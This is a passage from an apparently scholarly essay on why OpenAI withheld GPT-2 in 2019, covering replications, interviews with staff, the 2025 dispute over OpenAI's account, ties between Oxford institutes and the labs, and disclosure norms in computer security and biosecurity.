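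More broadly, OpenAI described the decision as an experiment. In February it wrote that it wasn't sure it had chosen correctly, but that AI researchers would eventually need publication norms and a real case might help them think about the subject. In August it reported that Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had both adopted similar staged approaches. It also reported that AI21 Labs had released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own generator, noting that this equalled the public versions of its competitors' models. By October CNAS, a Washington think tank, had also argued for such norms in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019).

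None of this disproves the publicity motive. OpenAI could have made a highly public announcement to get attention, to start a debate, or both. But publicity alone doesn't explain its later conduct, since a company that only wanted headlines would have had little reason to take on the slow work of negotiating sharing agreements with four universities and institutes.

### Two replications

Connor Leahy, a computer-science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to build the full model himself. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) estimates that this took him about 200 hours and €600–800; the cost was that low because Google lent him the expensive computing for free. He promised to release the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". On 6 June he explained his reasons in an essay of about 11,000 words and asked readers to change his mind.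 A week later, according to the dates on his list of posts (Leahy 2019), he announced that he would not release it.

Leahy had talked for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI and had learned more about the model's possible dangers, but he still wasn't convinced. A later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, persuaded him. Leahy came to think that safety norms mattered more than GPT-2 itself, because a researcher would at some point build something truly dangerous and the field would need accepted norms before then. He thought that if researchers punished one another for delaying a release, even over a mistaken worry, they would end up in "a race to the bottom in terms of safety precautions".

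The LessWrong writer described Leahy's consultation as the way to avoid "Bostrom's unilateralist curse". Leahy asked others before acting and gave way while still holding most of his original opinions, which resembles Bostrom and colleagues' advice to comply even without agreeing. But in the passages quoted in the post, Leahy talks about trust and norms, and the reference to Bostrom comes from the post's writer. Leahy also had plenty of support, perhaps from a majority of those who wrote to him, and might have released the model if he had treated their replies as a vote. He deferred to the people who were worried because he wanted to set a precedent for the future, not because their doubts had convinced him that he was overestimating the benefits.

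Leahy also gave up very little by withholding his model, because it was poor. His *Addendum* (2019) reports scores for how badly each model predicts a set of texts, where lower is better. On one standard test, OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and his scored 109.47. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. He still thought that its faults were easy to fix, that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that publishing it would undermine his message.

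Commenters on LessWrong offered a less flattering explanation. One suggested that Leahy had made grand claims for a model that then failed, and that withholding it for admirable reasons was the most dignified way out. The post's author replied that an hour of friendly attention from a famous company hadn't moved Leahy, which would be odd if he mainly wanted status. But the author also found a comment in which Leahy agreed that the gesture was symbolic and said this had affected his thinking. The case is therefore weak evidence about what people do when restraint requires sacrifice. Another commenter thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately first, but Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement.

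Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, released a 1.5-billion-parameter model before OpenAI released its own. Its scores were similar to those of OpenAI's model on most tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the value of the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000. The University of Washington team's partial release of its generator, Grover, made the full release of the Brown model easier, because Gokaslan and Cohen could adapt Grover's code.

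Gokaslan and colleagues justified publishing their replication of GPT-2 by arguing that if two beginners could replicate the model, a great many others could too, so OpenAI's delay protected very little. They also argued that publishing a large language model would help defenders, because such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They had tried several times, without success, to reach OpenAI's researchers, but they wanted to clarify technical details, not to ask whether they should publish. They do not mention consulting the other groups able to release a model.

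This broadly matches what the theory of the curse predicts. More than five groups had the ability, most held back, and the restraint lasted until one team judged differently. The case gives less support to the theory's normative claim, because the curse is harmful only if the release is, and OpenAI found little misuse. The other groups' restraint does not establish that release was a bad idea, because they did not judge independently. They all had OpenAI's example to consider, and some may have kept a proprietary model to themselves for commercial reasons without forming any view about the public good. If six laboratories had judged independently, their restraint would have been stronger evidence, since the simple model used earlier gives exactly one release with probability 0.40 if release is worth −1, but less than 0.001 if it is worth +1.

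The delay was always going to be temporary. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) described how cheaply anyone could by then train the smallest version from scratch. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a research group that publishes large language models. EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* argued that well-funded organisations were acquiring such models anyway, that the most dangerous 1% of actors would probably do over 99% of the damage, and that trying to keep the technology from them was futile. It cited Leahy's writing to support the claim that delaying a release solves nothing.

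## What participants and interviewers report about the decision

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, recorded a podcast interview on 14 February 2019, the day the company announced GPT-2. They spoke before anyone knew how the release would turn out, so their answers are a useful check on later accounts of the decision from OpenAI and its staff.

### On the day of the announcement

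*Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances* is an interview by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems. In it, Brundage pointed out that researchers had held back models and code before. He thought OpenAI differed in withholding GPT-2 explicitly because of possible misuse, and in explaining this publicly to start a debate. It was trying to establish the practice as "an explicit norm at AI Labs". He was also struck by how fast GPT-2 could produce coherent text, and by how easily anyone can copy a trained model.

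Clark compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the lawn. He said most manufacturers would not open their press campaign by mentioning the leak, but OpenAI had done roughly that. He believed journalists thought the harms of AI received too little coverage, and he wanted to see whether giving them the story would lead to a better discussion. So OpenAI did seek publicity, as its critics suspected, though Clark described a better motive than they did. The idea of attention hazards probably did not influence the decision, since he was deliberately drawing attention to the danger.

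The highlights that 80,000 Hours printed contain one of FHI's three terms, "information hazard". Clark, OpenAI's policy director, used it when discussing whether AI researchers should talk to the armed forces. He accepted that sensitive information could leak that way, but he favoured talking to them anyway, because otherwise they might build autonomous drone swarms without the safety measures that researchers would recommend. He didn't explain the term, so he was familiar with at least one of FHI's ideas on the day of the announcement. He also mentioned that Matthew van der Merwe, whom he believed to be at FHI, wrote a section of his newsletter. This is better evidence of a link between FHI and OpenAI than anything in OpenAI's published reasons, but Clark was talking about armies, and the highlights alone can't show whether he thought about GPT-2 in the same way.

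Brundage named "collective action problems" as a concern shared by people who worry about AI's near future and people who worry about its distant future. These problems loosely resemble the unilateralist's curse, but they usually arise because each party gains by ignoring the common interest. The curse can affect even people who care only about the common interest.

### What OpenAI's staff told Shevlane

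*The Artefacts of Intelligence* relies on Shevlane's interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, most lasting about an hour. He met some of them at conferences and found others by sending bulk emails to people who had written papers. Most people he emailed did not reply, and he thought those who did were probably more interested than their colleagues in risk or publishing. Several seemed to regard him almost as a journalist and defended the field's existing habits. Because he gave most interviewees pseudonyms, readers cannot tell whether his OpenAI sources include people who had spoken to 80,000 Hours, so agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than it appears.

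Shevlane was connected to FHI through his work at GovAI and a paper he wrote with Dafoe on the effects of publishing AI research, so he would have recognised the institute's ideas if his interviewees had raised them. But he was studying the research field as a whole, and he did not have free access to OpenAI's internal discussions. He took his main concept, the "knowledge-control regime" (a set of rules about who may do what with a piece of knowledge), from Stephen Hilgartner's work on the Human Genome Project.

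A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, gave the fullest account of the decision. Staff played with GPT-2 during 2018 and asked people outside the company whether to worry about "deep fakes for text". Some told Cameron not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he sat in an airport generating false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He was startled by how good the stories had become, and colleagues grew more alarmed when he posted samples on the company's messaging system.

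Concern about misuse was only one reason for withholding the model. Cameron said that withholding it was also "a symbolic thing", and Robin, a member of the policy team, agreed that there was some symbolism. Cameron expected progress to keep accelerating. He argued that if laboratories did not begin changing their publication norms while doing so would "seem like a big joke", they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter a great deal.

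He also described a motive that a company would be unlikely to announce. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related system and listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting applications. Cameron concluded that others would soon be talking about the technology and that Google would not try an unusual release policy. "We should try and frame this," he remembered thinking. In Cameron's account, the prospect of a similar model elsewhere was a reason for OpenAI to speak first, whereas someone applying the theory of the unilateralist's curse would have had a reason to contact Google.

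In Shevlane's account of how OpenAI reached its decision, neither Cameron nor Robin uses any of the three ideas. Shevlane cites the paper on the unilateralist's curse in a footnote about people who think laboratories must coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. He counts some of OpenAI's staff among them. But he added the citation himself, and a race to the bottom is more a collective action problem than a case of the curse.

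The concern about misuse had other sources too. The earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane found was by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow in 2016. Goodfellow was objecting to the view, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had helped to spread, that the main danger was a machine pursuing goals nobody intended. He thought this view "dangerously limited", because people would use AI to harm each other. In 2018 a group of mostly Oxford and Cambridge academics, together with OpenAI staff, published a long report on malicious use, with Brundage as its first author. It raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay or abandon publication for security reasons, but did not answer it. A co-author at OpenAI told Shevlane that it was easy to talk about publication norms and harder "to actually do something about it". The report is a more convincing source for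 the GPT-2 decision than Bostrom's paper on information hazards, because it came out only a year before the decision, some of the same people worked on both, and it raised the question that OpenAI went on to answer.

### Why other laboratories held back

Shevlane also asked why other groups followed OpenAI's example, and few of the reasons he heard had much to do with risk. Someone at Hugging Face said it would have been unfair to release a large model before OpenAI did, after borrowing so much from GPT-2, and that the company had assumed OpenAI would soon release its own. According to Cameron, NVIDIA withheld the weights of an 8.3-billion-parameter model to avoid bad publicity. Rowan Zellers, who led the University of Washington project, thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers could not then study defences. But he held back his largest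 version for a time because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way".

AI21 Labs came closest to the principle of conformity. It wrote that people were overemphasising the risk of fake news, but it followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. This is very close to complying in action while disagreeing in thought. But AI21 deferred to a single laboratory, and if OpenAI had misjudged the risk, everyone who deferred to it would have repeated the mistake.

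Commercial motives also encouraged release. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google's cloud-computing business had helped teams like his because it wanted published work showing what its chips, which compete with NVIDIA's, could do. The Google team asked him and his partner to release their model quietly, because it did not want headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power. The request was meant to protect Google's reputation, so it does not show concern about attention hazards, as a quiet release ordinarily might.

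Attention did influence Leahy. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 into "something magical, something scary", and that putting it off limits made it more enticing. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, though a small one, since Leahy never published his model. Restricting access had a similar downside, because Zellers and the Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 itself and built substitutes when they couldn't get the access they needed.

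Shlegeris, who persuaded Leahy to hold back, told Shevlane that he had begun by conceding that releasing the model would do little direct harm. He was worried about whether laboratories would have time to make far more powerful systems safe. His argument depends on the belief that future AI could be catastrophically dangerous, not on any of the three ideas about publishing. Shevlane calls Bostrom's *Superintelligence* a seminal text for the loose community that held this belief. Cameron's wish to change norms before they mattered also makes most sense given a similar belief. FHI may therefore have influenced the decision mainly by persuading people that very dangerous systems were coming, and less through its theories of disclosure. If so, it shares the credit with Shlegeris's own institute, which had long worked on the same danger.

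### What researchers thought science owed society

In Shevlane's reconstruction, OpenAI's policy implied a view of science in which research can harm society directly, so scientists should warn people of coming risks, watch how others use their work, and adjust the timing and content of later releases. He describes four opposing views among AI researchers.

One view is that scientists produce knowledge and society benefits from it. Shevlane asked the most senior researcher at a large industrial laboratory what he would do with a model he believed would do more harm than good. The researcher could not think of such a case, because he considered knowledge a net good. Shevlane replies that a trained model is also a tool, and that its makers often understand little about how it works. A developer who releases the weights may therefore spread a capability without adding much knowledge.

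Another view is that scientists are powerless and that society decides what a technology does. A professor who also worked at a technology company said that even a pen can be used to stab someone in the eye. A doctoral student in Canada expected his own research to be "pretty harmful", but carried on because he thought someone else would do it if he stopped. Researchers at the software company Salesforce made a scholarly case for this view, arguing that users shape what a model becomes and that scientists can't be relied on to restrain themselves. They released a 1.6-billion-parameter text generator at about the same time. Shevlane finds their argument circular because it uses scientists' lack of restraint to justify their own.

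The Salesforce researchers noted that training GPT-2 might cost $250,000, while adapting a finished model to a new task could cost $3. They took this as evidence that the original laboratory has little control. Robin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts, arguing that a laboratory that uploads its weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use them.

In one of Shevlane's other two categories, society is a threat to science, so scientists must manage the public's perception of AI. In the other, society participates in the decision about release.

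The first of these views contradicts the premise of *Information Hazards*, that true information can do harm. Shevlane heard it repeatedly, even though the sample probably leaned towards people who already cared about risk. By 2019 Bostrom's paper had been in print for eight years, but its central claim was evidently far from widely accepted in machine learning. OpenAI's policy staff must have drawn their caution at least partly from outside that field. FHI is one possible source, but so are computer security and the recent alarm over election misinformation.

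### Clark's second thoughts

Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, returned to GPT-2 in a 2024 essay. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes him comparing forecasts of AI risk to financial bets, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still lose everything by getting the timing wrong. Clark thought sound forecasts of harm would eventually come true, but that he and others had a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of the harm. He called this a "big problem" for anyone using imagined future risks to justify policy now.

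He was thinking largely of government, and warned that states seldom give back the powers they acquire. In another passage, quoted in *gpt2 five years on*, he said he preferred a few ideas that would be good in any future to a confident bet on one particular future. He still supported OpenAI's original recommendation that governments monitor the spread of AI and measure its progress.

Clark wrote this knowing that GPT-2 had done little damage, so it is better evidence of what he would advise in 2024 than of what he thought in 2019. But hindsight seems to have changed only his judgement of the decision, not his account of the motive. He still describes people who feared real harms and acted on a forecast, which is consistent with what Brundage said on the day. His admission of error also makes his account somewhat more credible, since someone polishing his record would be inclined to leave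 it out.

### The dispute of 2025

OpenAI gave a different explanation in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to arrive in a single leap. On that assumption, it could only practise for the moment by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which was "the approach we took for GPT‑2". It had since come to see AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and now favoured "iterative deployment", in which a developer releases each system and learns from its use how to make the next one safe.

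OpenAI thus claimed that a belief in sudden progress had made it more cautious in 2019 than GPT-2's abilities seemed to call for. It did not write that its fears of misuse had been mistaken. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, interpreted the passage as conceding that the critics had been right. Another version may have been worded more harshly. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the passage with "disproportionate" caution instead of "outsized", and without "initially" before the statement that OpenAI did not release the model.

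Brundage, who had left the company, objected on X. He wrote that "none of" the GPT-2 decision had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. Nolan reports that Brundage feared the new history would place the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, so that the company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

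Brundage's 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours supports his denial. On the day of the announcement, he said that the sharp distinction between short-term and long-term concerns about AI was overblown. He thought it rested on overconfident views in which AI is unimportant until it suddenly becomes enormously important, and that the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". He said this six years before the argument, so he is very unlikely to have been preparing for it. He was one employee, and OpenAI's executives may have seen things differently, but Cameron also described progress to Shevlane as rapid and accelerating, not as a single leap.

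OpenAI's claim that it was practising is better supported. Cameron wanted to establish norms before they were needed, and both he and Robin acknowledged the symbolism. But someone who expects steady progress towards dangerous systems has as much reason to rehearse as someone who expects a jump. OpenAI seems to have attributed its staff's real motive to a belief that at least one of the people closest to the decision rejected at the time. This revised history makes it easier to present the company's later policy of releasing and learning as correcting an old mistake.

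Events were also less orderly than Brundage's account suggests. OpenAI published no schedule for the larger models when it announced GPT-2, and Cameron recalled a colleague warning him in April that the team was "nowhere near" having the research it needed to make good decisions about them. Much of what OpenAI later said it had learned from deployment came from the interface it began using in June 2020 to offer newer models. OpenAI reported in *language model safety and misuse* that misuse there often took different forms from those it had feared most. thezvi defends the original caution by arguing that OpenAI was testing the risk while it could still turn the model off, but this was true only of the sizes it had not yet released.

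Brundage was defending a decision he had helped to make, and OpenAI was defending its current way of doing business. The reasons Brundage gave on the first day, fear of misuse and the wish to set a norm, have held up best, because Cameron repeated them in 2020, when they were no longer needed to introduce a product. Only Cameron recalls the aim of framing the story before Google could, but his account is easier to believe because it does him and his company no particular credit. Neither OpenAI's 2025 post nor the remarks by Brundage that Nolan quotes contain any of FHI's three ideas, even though the dispute was about which philosophy had guided the release.

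## People, workshops and money linking Oxford to the laboratories

Brundage, Clark and Askell, who explained GPT-2 to 80,000 Hours in February 2019, had all attended the same workshop in Oxford almost exactly two years earlier. Brundage, then at FHI, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired the workshop, titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Allan Dafoe, who later commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement, and Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, also attended.

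*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists 36 workshop participants, eight of them affiliated with FHI. On the first day, experts gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and smaller groups discussed threats and defences. On the second day, some participants voted on which measures seemed useful and workable. Stuart Armstrong of FHI, who had written about the unilateralist's curse, took part, but none of the three people who wrote the published paper on it are on the list. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. If Armstrong explained the curse to Clark there, the rule would have prevented participants from naming him as the source.

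### The report on malicious use

The report that came out of the workshop a year later has 26 authors, of whom seven gave FHI as an affiliation and three worked at OpenAI. It covers deliberate misuse of AI that existed or seemed plausible within five years, such as automated hacking, attacks with drones and mass-produced propaganda. Its four recommendations are broad:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
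2. AI researchers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning that it can serve harmful ends as well as beneficial ones. They should let this affect their priorities and norms, and warn the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application.
3. The field should borrow best practices from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society, businesses and experts on national security.

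A laboratory could accept all four without changing what it published. The proposals on openness are more specific, but Brundage and colleagues offer them as research topics and stress that openness has clear benefits.

One proposal is for researchers to assess the risks of a capability becoming widely available, and then decide how much to disclose. They could publish a vague description, an outline of the algorithm, or the full code with trained models and tutorials. The less they disclose, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the work, which hinders both criminals and honest researchers.

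Brundage and colleagues discuss central access, in which customers use a model on the provider's computers without receiving a copy. The provider can forbid malicious uses in its terms and limit how fast anyone uses the service, which makes large-scale abuse harder. Companies already sold image recognition this way. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might reconstruct a model by sending it many queries. They also report that some participants thought concentrated power was the biggest threat from AI, and central access could concentrate power further.

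Developers could also share a hazardous capability only with organisations that meet certain criteria, such as good security or a willingness to accept inspections. If these organisations found no harm in wider release, the developers would then publish. This idea was modelled on the arrangements through which companies tell one another about cyberattacks.

OpenAI did something similar in 2019 when it gave four research institutions the full GPT-2 before the public. It also explained its reasons at length, as Brundage and colleagues had recommended. They worried that companies would use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, so their report asked anyone who adopted new publication practices to state their reasons publicly. On this point, their advice differs most from what the idea of attention hazards implies. The report does not, however, propose staged release.

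### What the report took from FHI

Brundage and colleagues name none of the three ideas. The only work by Bostrom they cite is *Superintelligence*, in their conclusion. They almost certainly knew of his other work, since seven of them were his colleagues and they thank him among the people who commented on drafts or discussed related topics. They also cite a paper by FHI researchers on making scientists bear the cost of the risks their work imposes on the public.

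The report excludes dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as a race between developers that leads them to neglect safety. It therefore leaves out the unilateralist's curse, which is one of these dangers.

The report's scope doesn't explain why information hazards are absent from it. Assessing a result before publication is a way of managing such a hazard, but the report credits the practice to biotechnology and computer security. It also suggests that institutions could hold back AI research until someone had developed suitable safety measures. This is a looser counterpart to differential technological development, and the report's analogy is again with software, where a researcher who finds a flaw gives the vendor time to fix it before publishing. Bostrom's concepts could have supplied these proposals, but the report names other sources.

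### Careers and dates

A move from Oxford to a laboratory can help explain a decision only if the move came before the decision. Of the five people below, only Brundage had joined a laboratory before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

| Person | Connection with FHI or GovAI | Company post | What they could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | FHI, until 2018 | OpenAI, 2018–2024 | GPT-2's staged release and later release policies |
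| Allan Dafoe | Led FHI's AI governance programme from 2017 | DeepMind, from 2021 | DeepMind's policies on advanced models |
| Jade Leung | Early member of the governance programme | OpenAI, until 2023 | Preparations for GPT-4 |
| Toby Shevlane | GovAI researcher | DeepMind, by 2023 | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Rosie Campbell | No known post at FHI | OpenAI, until 2024 | Preparations for GPT-4 |

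Brundage still gave FHI as his affiliation in February 2018, but a year later he was speaking for OpenAI. As a member of its policy team, he could argue for withholding a model but could not order it. Michael Page and Amanda Askell of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that ran a joint project with FHI, attended the 2017 workshop. Both later joined OpenAI, Page by the time the report came out and Askell by the time of GPT-2.

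Dafoe was still at FHI when he commented on OpenAI's draft, so he could influence the company only as an outside adviser. His later post at DeepMind gave him a more regular way to affect decisions. Shevlane had studied laboratories' publication practices at Oxford, and at DeepMind he was first author of *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which proposes testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. Dafoe and Leung were co-authors, as were Clark, Avin and two others who had written the 2018 report. By then, people who had met at a workshop were writing about release decisions from inside several laboratories.

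OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 credits Brundage, Leung and Campbell, but among several hundred contributors, so the credit is little evidence of what any of them changed. Leung then went into government. Before joining OpenAI, Campbell worked at a research centre in Berkeley and then on publication norms at the Partnership on AI. Her career is a useful comparison because she reached much the same kind of post as the others without working at FHI. These moves came after OpenAI first withheld a model, so they can't explain that decision. At most they help to explain why the practice lasted, or what form it took.

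These connections spread further as people moved between laboratories. Amodei and Clark left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, and Askell joined them there. Anthropic therefore began with several people who had discussed misuse in Oxford, though by then they had also spent years dealing with it at OpenAI.

Since leaving Oxford, GovAI has trained many more people for this work. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 74 participants in its three-month fellowships that year, a record, and lists Google DeepMind among the places where alumni of its programmes found work. AI companies also asked GovAI's researchers for advice while writing their safety and security policies. In the summary of the year, GovAI's director does not name the companies or describe what they changed in response. The fellows had presumably applied because they already wanted to work on AI governance, so the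 fellowship may have affected their skills and contacts more than their convictions.

### Who paid

Bostrom and his colleagues developed the three ideas before FHI had much money from funders concerned specifically with AI. According to Sandberg, about 60% of its funding up to 2016 came from the Martin School at Oxford, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy's first major grant came in 2017, too late to have paid for the ideas, though it may have helped them spread.

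That grant was for £1.6m. Another £13.3m followed in 2018, but a large part of it went unspent because hiring was slow and the faculty then imposed a freeze. Open Philanthropy has also supported GovAI as an independent organisation.

In 2017 the same foundation awarded OpenAI $30m over three years, far more than it gave FHI that year. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Helen Toner, who attended the Oxford workshop for the foundation and co-wrote the report on malicious use, joined the board in 2021. Elon Musk provided an earlier financial link by funding most of the first grants made by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. FHI researchers received $1.8m in that 2015 round, the year Musk co-founded OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute also helped to pay for the malicious use report.

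Common funding could explain a good deal even if FHI's ideas had no influence. A foundation worried about advanced AI will tend to support organisations that share its worry, and this alone may make them resemble one another. Its grants pay for policy staff, who move between the few employers that want their skills and pick up the same vocabulary. A board member can also press for caution directly. In that case FHI's papers and OpenAI's restraint would both have come from the same concern, and OpenAI would have shown the same restraint without the papers.

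But Bostrom may have contributed to the foundation's concern. Sandberg dates the substantial increase in FHI's funding to the success of *Superintelligence*, so Bostrom may have influenced some of the funders. If so, FHI affected OpenAI partly through its funders, and again through Bostrom's warnings about advanced AI rather than his views on publishing.

### Two readings of the same connections

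The case for crediting FHI with the GPT-2 decision rests on an unusually complete sequence of events. Brundage, an FHI researcher, organised a workshop on misuse and invited two people from OpenAI. He then wrote a report with them that asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publication, and suggested sharing dangerous work with trusted groups first. OpenAI hired him. Within about a year, it delayed publishing GPT-2, shared the model with selected institutions and gave its reasons, which Brundage helped explain. On this reading, the lack of citations to Bostrom hardly matters, because Brundage had worked alongside the people who developed the ideas and didn't need to look them up.

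The other reading is that OpenAI's staff were concerned about AI's risks before they went to Oxford. Amodei had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), about accidents in machine-learning systems, and he and Clark presumably attended a workshop on misuse because the subject worried them. Three OpenAI employees were among Brundage's co-authors, so the company knew his opinions in detail when it hired him and may have chosen him because it agreed with them. If he had declined, it could have looked for someone similar. Brundage's opinions also may not have come from FHI. He was also affiliated with Arizona State University, where he took a doctorate on the social dimensions of science and technology, a field with its own literature on how researchers should anticipate harm.

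Selection explains well why OpenAI was receptive, but it explains the details of the GPT-2 release less well. A company that only feared misuse could have kept the model to itself and said nothing. Sharing it with outside institutions and publishing the reasons both have precedents in the 2018 report, and Brundage is the most plausible person to have brought these ideas to OpenAI. FHI deserves some credit for that, much more for employing him and helping to organise the workshop than for the unilateralist's curse or Bostrom's typology of information hazards, neither of which the report uses.

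Taking part did not commit anyone to a particular policy. Brundage and colleagues admit that they still disagreed on many points. One of them, Peter Eckersley, represented the EFF, which criticised OpenAI a year later for withholding GPT-2.

DeepMind's history is also evidence against inferring release policy from personal connections. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in 2011, soon after he had started the company, and the institute circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* there. Three people from DeepMind and two from OpenAI attended the 2017 workshop, and one of the DeepMind attendees, Jan Leike, also had a post at FHI. If such ties were enough to produce a new release policy, DeepMind had at least as much reason as OpenAI to announce one by 2019. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind had never made openness part of its public identity and could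 withhold a model without explanation. OpenAI had promised openness in its name, so it had to justify withholding a model publicly, regardless of who had persuaded it to do so.

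## Disclosure rules in computer security and biosecurity as rival sources

OpenAI justified withholding GPT-2 by pointing to computer security and biotechnology, and it took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security. People in both fields had been arguing about dangerous publications since long before FHI existed. A rival explanation, then, is that OpenAI's staff may have known how careful people in other professions handle dangerous findings and done something similar. On this account, Bostrom and his colleagues put into general terms what security engineers and microbiologists were already doing, and a laboratory that had never heard of FHI could have made the same choice in 2019.

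### How coordinated disclosure works

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software has an awkward choice. Users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, but publishing it also informs attackers. Coordinated disclosure deals with this by telling people in a fixed order:

1. The finder sends a private technical report to the vendor, the company or open-source project responsible for the software.
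2. The finder tells the vendor when the details will become public.
3. The vendor writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.
4. Users install the patch.
5. The finder publishes the details, even if the vendor has missed the deadline.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and states the deadline in every report it sends (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor issues a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. Otherwise it normally publishes on day 90. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows an extra 14 days for a vendor that has nearly finished, and cuts the 90 days to seven if someone is already using the flaw to attack users.

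The deadline gives vendors a reason to hurry. When the team revised its rules for 2020, Security Magazine reported that vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws within 90 days. The team added 30 days for installation in 2021 because, as The Record explained, large companies can take weeks to update their machines.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product the flaw is in and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wanted to give earlier notice to companies that build on other people's software and have to pass on the fix. In Bostrom's terms the announcement is an attention hazard, because attackers learn from it where to look. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

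### The quarrel over full disclosure

This procedure is a compromise between two camps whose argument is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked some of the most respected locks in Britain. A book compiled from his papers soon afterwards contained what became the standard defence of openness: burglars already knew more about the subject than anyone could teach them.

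The modern dispute began after 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled a large part of the early internet. The American government responded by funding CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passed reports of flaws to vendors and kept the details private. Some vendors did nothing for months. In 1993 impatient researchers started Bugtraq, a mailing list on which they published flaws in full, sometimes with working attack code, to shame vendors into acting. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called this "information anarchy" in 2001. By then CERT had adopted a 45-day deadline for publishing flaws, and others chose their own. Microsoft later replaced the word "responsible" with "coordinated", because the older term implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible.

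So the tradition that OpenAI invoked includes a strong suspicion of secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) write in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that security specialists have resisted secrecy for decades, often despite pressure from industry.

That suspicion makes most sense where repairs are easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a 2003 case in which a computer-security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only good remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had followed the habits of computer security, where a vendor can send a repair to millions of machines overnight.

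### Publishing dangerous biology

Biologists deal with hazards that may never have a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine. Biology therefore looks like a more natural source than computer security for a decision to withhold something.

Biosecurity's most famous precedent, the Asilomar meeting of February 1975, is an example of pausing research and only loosely one of withholding it. The scientists who met there, after a voluntary pause the previous year, were worried about accidents. They agreed to match laboratory safety precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to put off a few experiments altogether. They left biological weapons off the agenda and did not propose keeping results secret.

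Publication became the main issue in biosecurity after the terrorist attacks of 2001. A committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, issued *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2004. The Fink report named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published them, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. The committee wanted scientists and journals to do most of the reviewing themselves, with advice from a new national board. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to fill that role.

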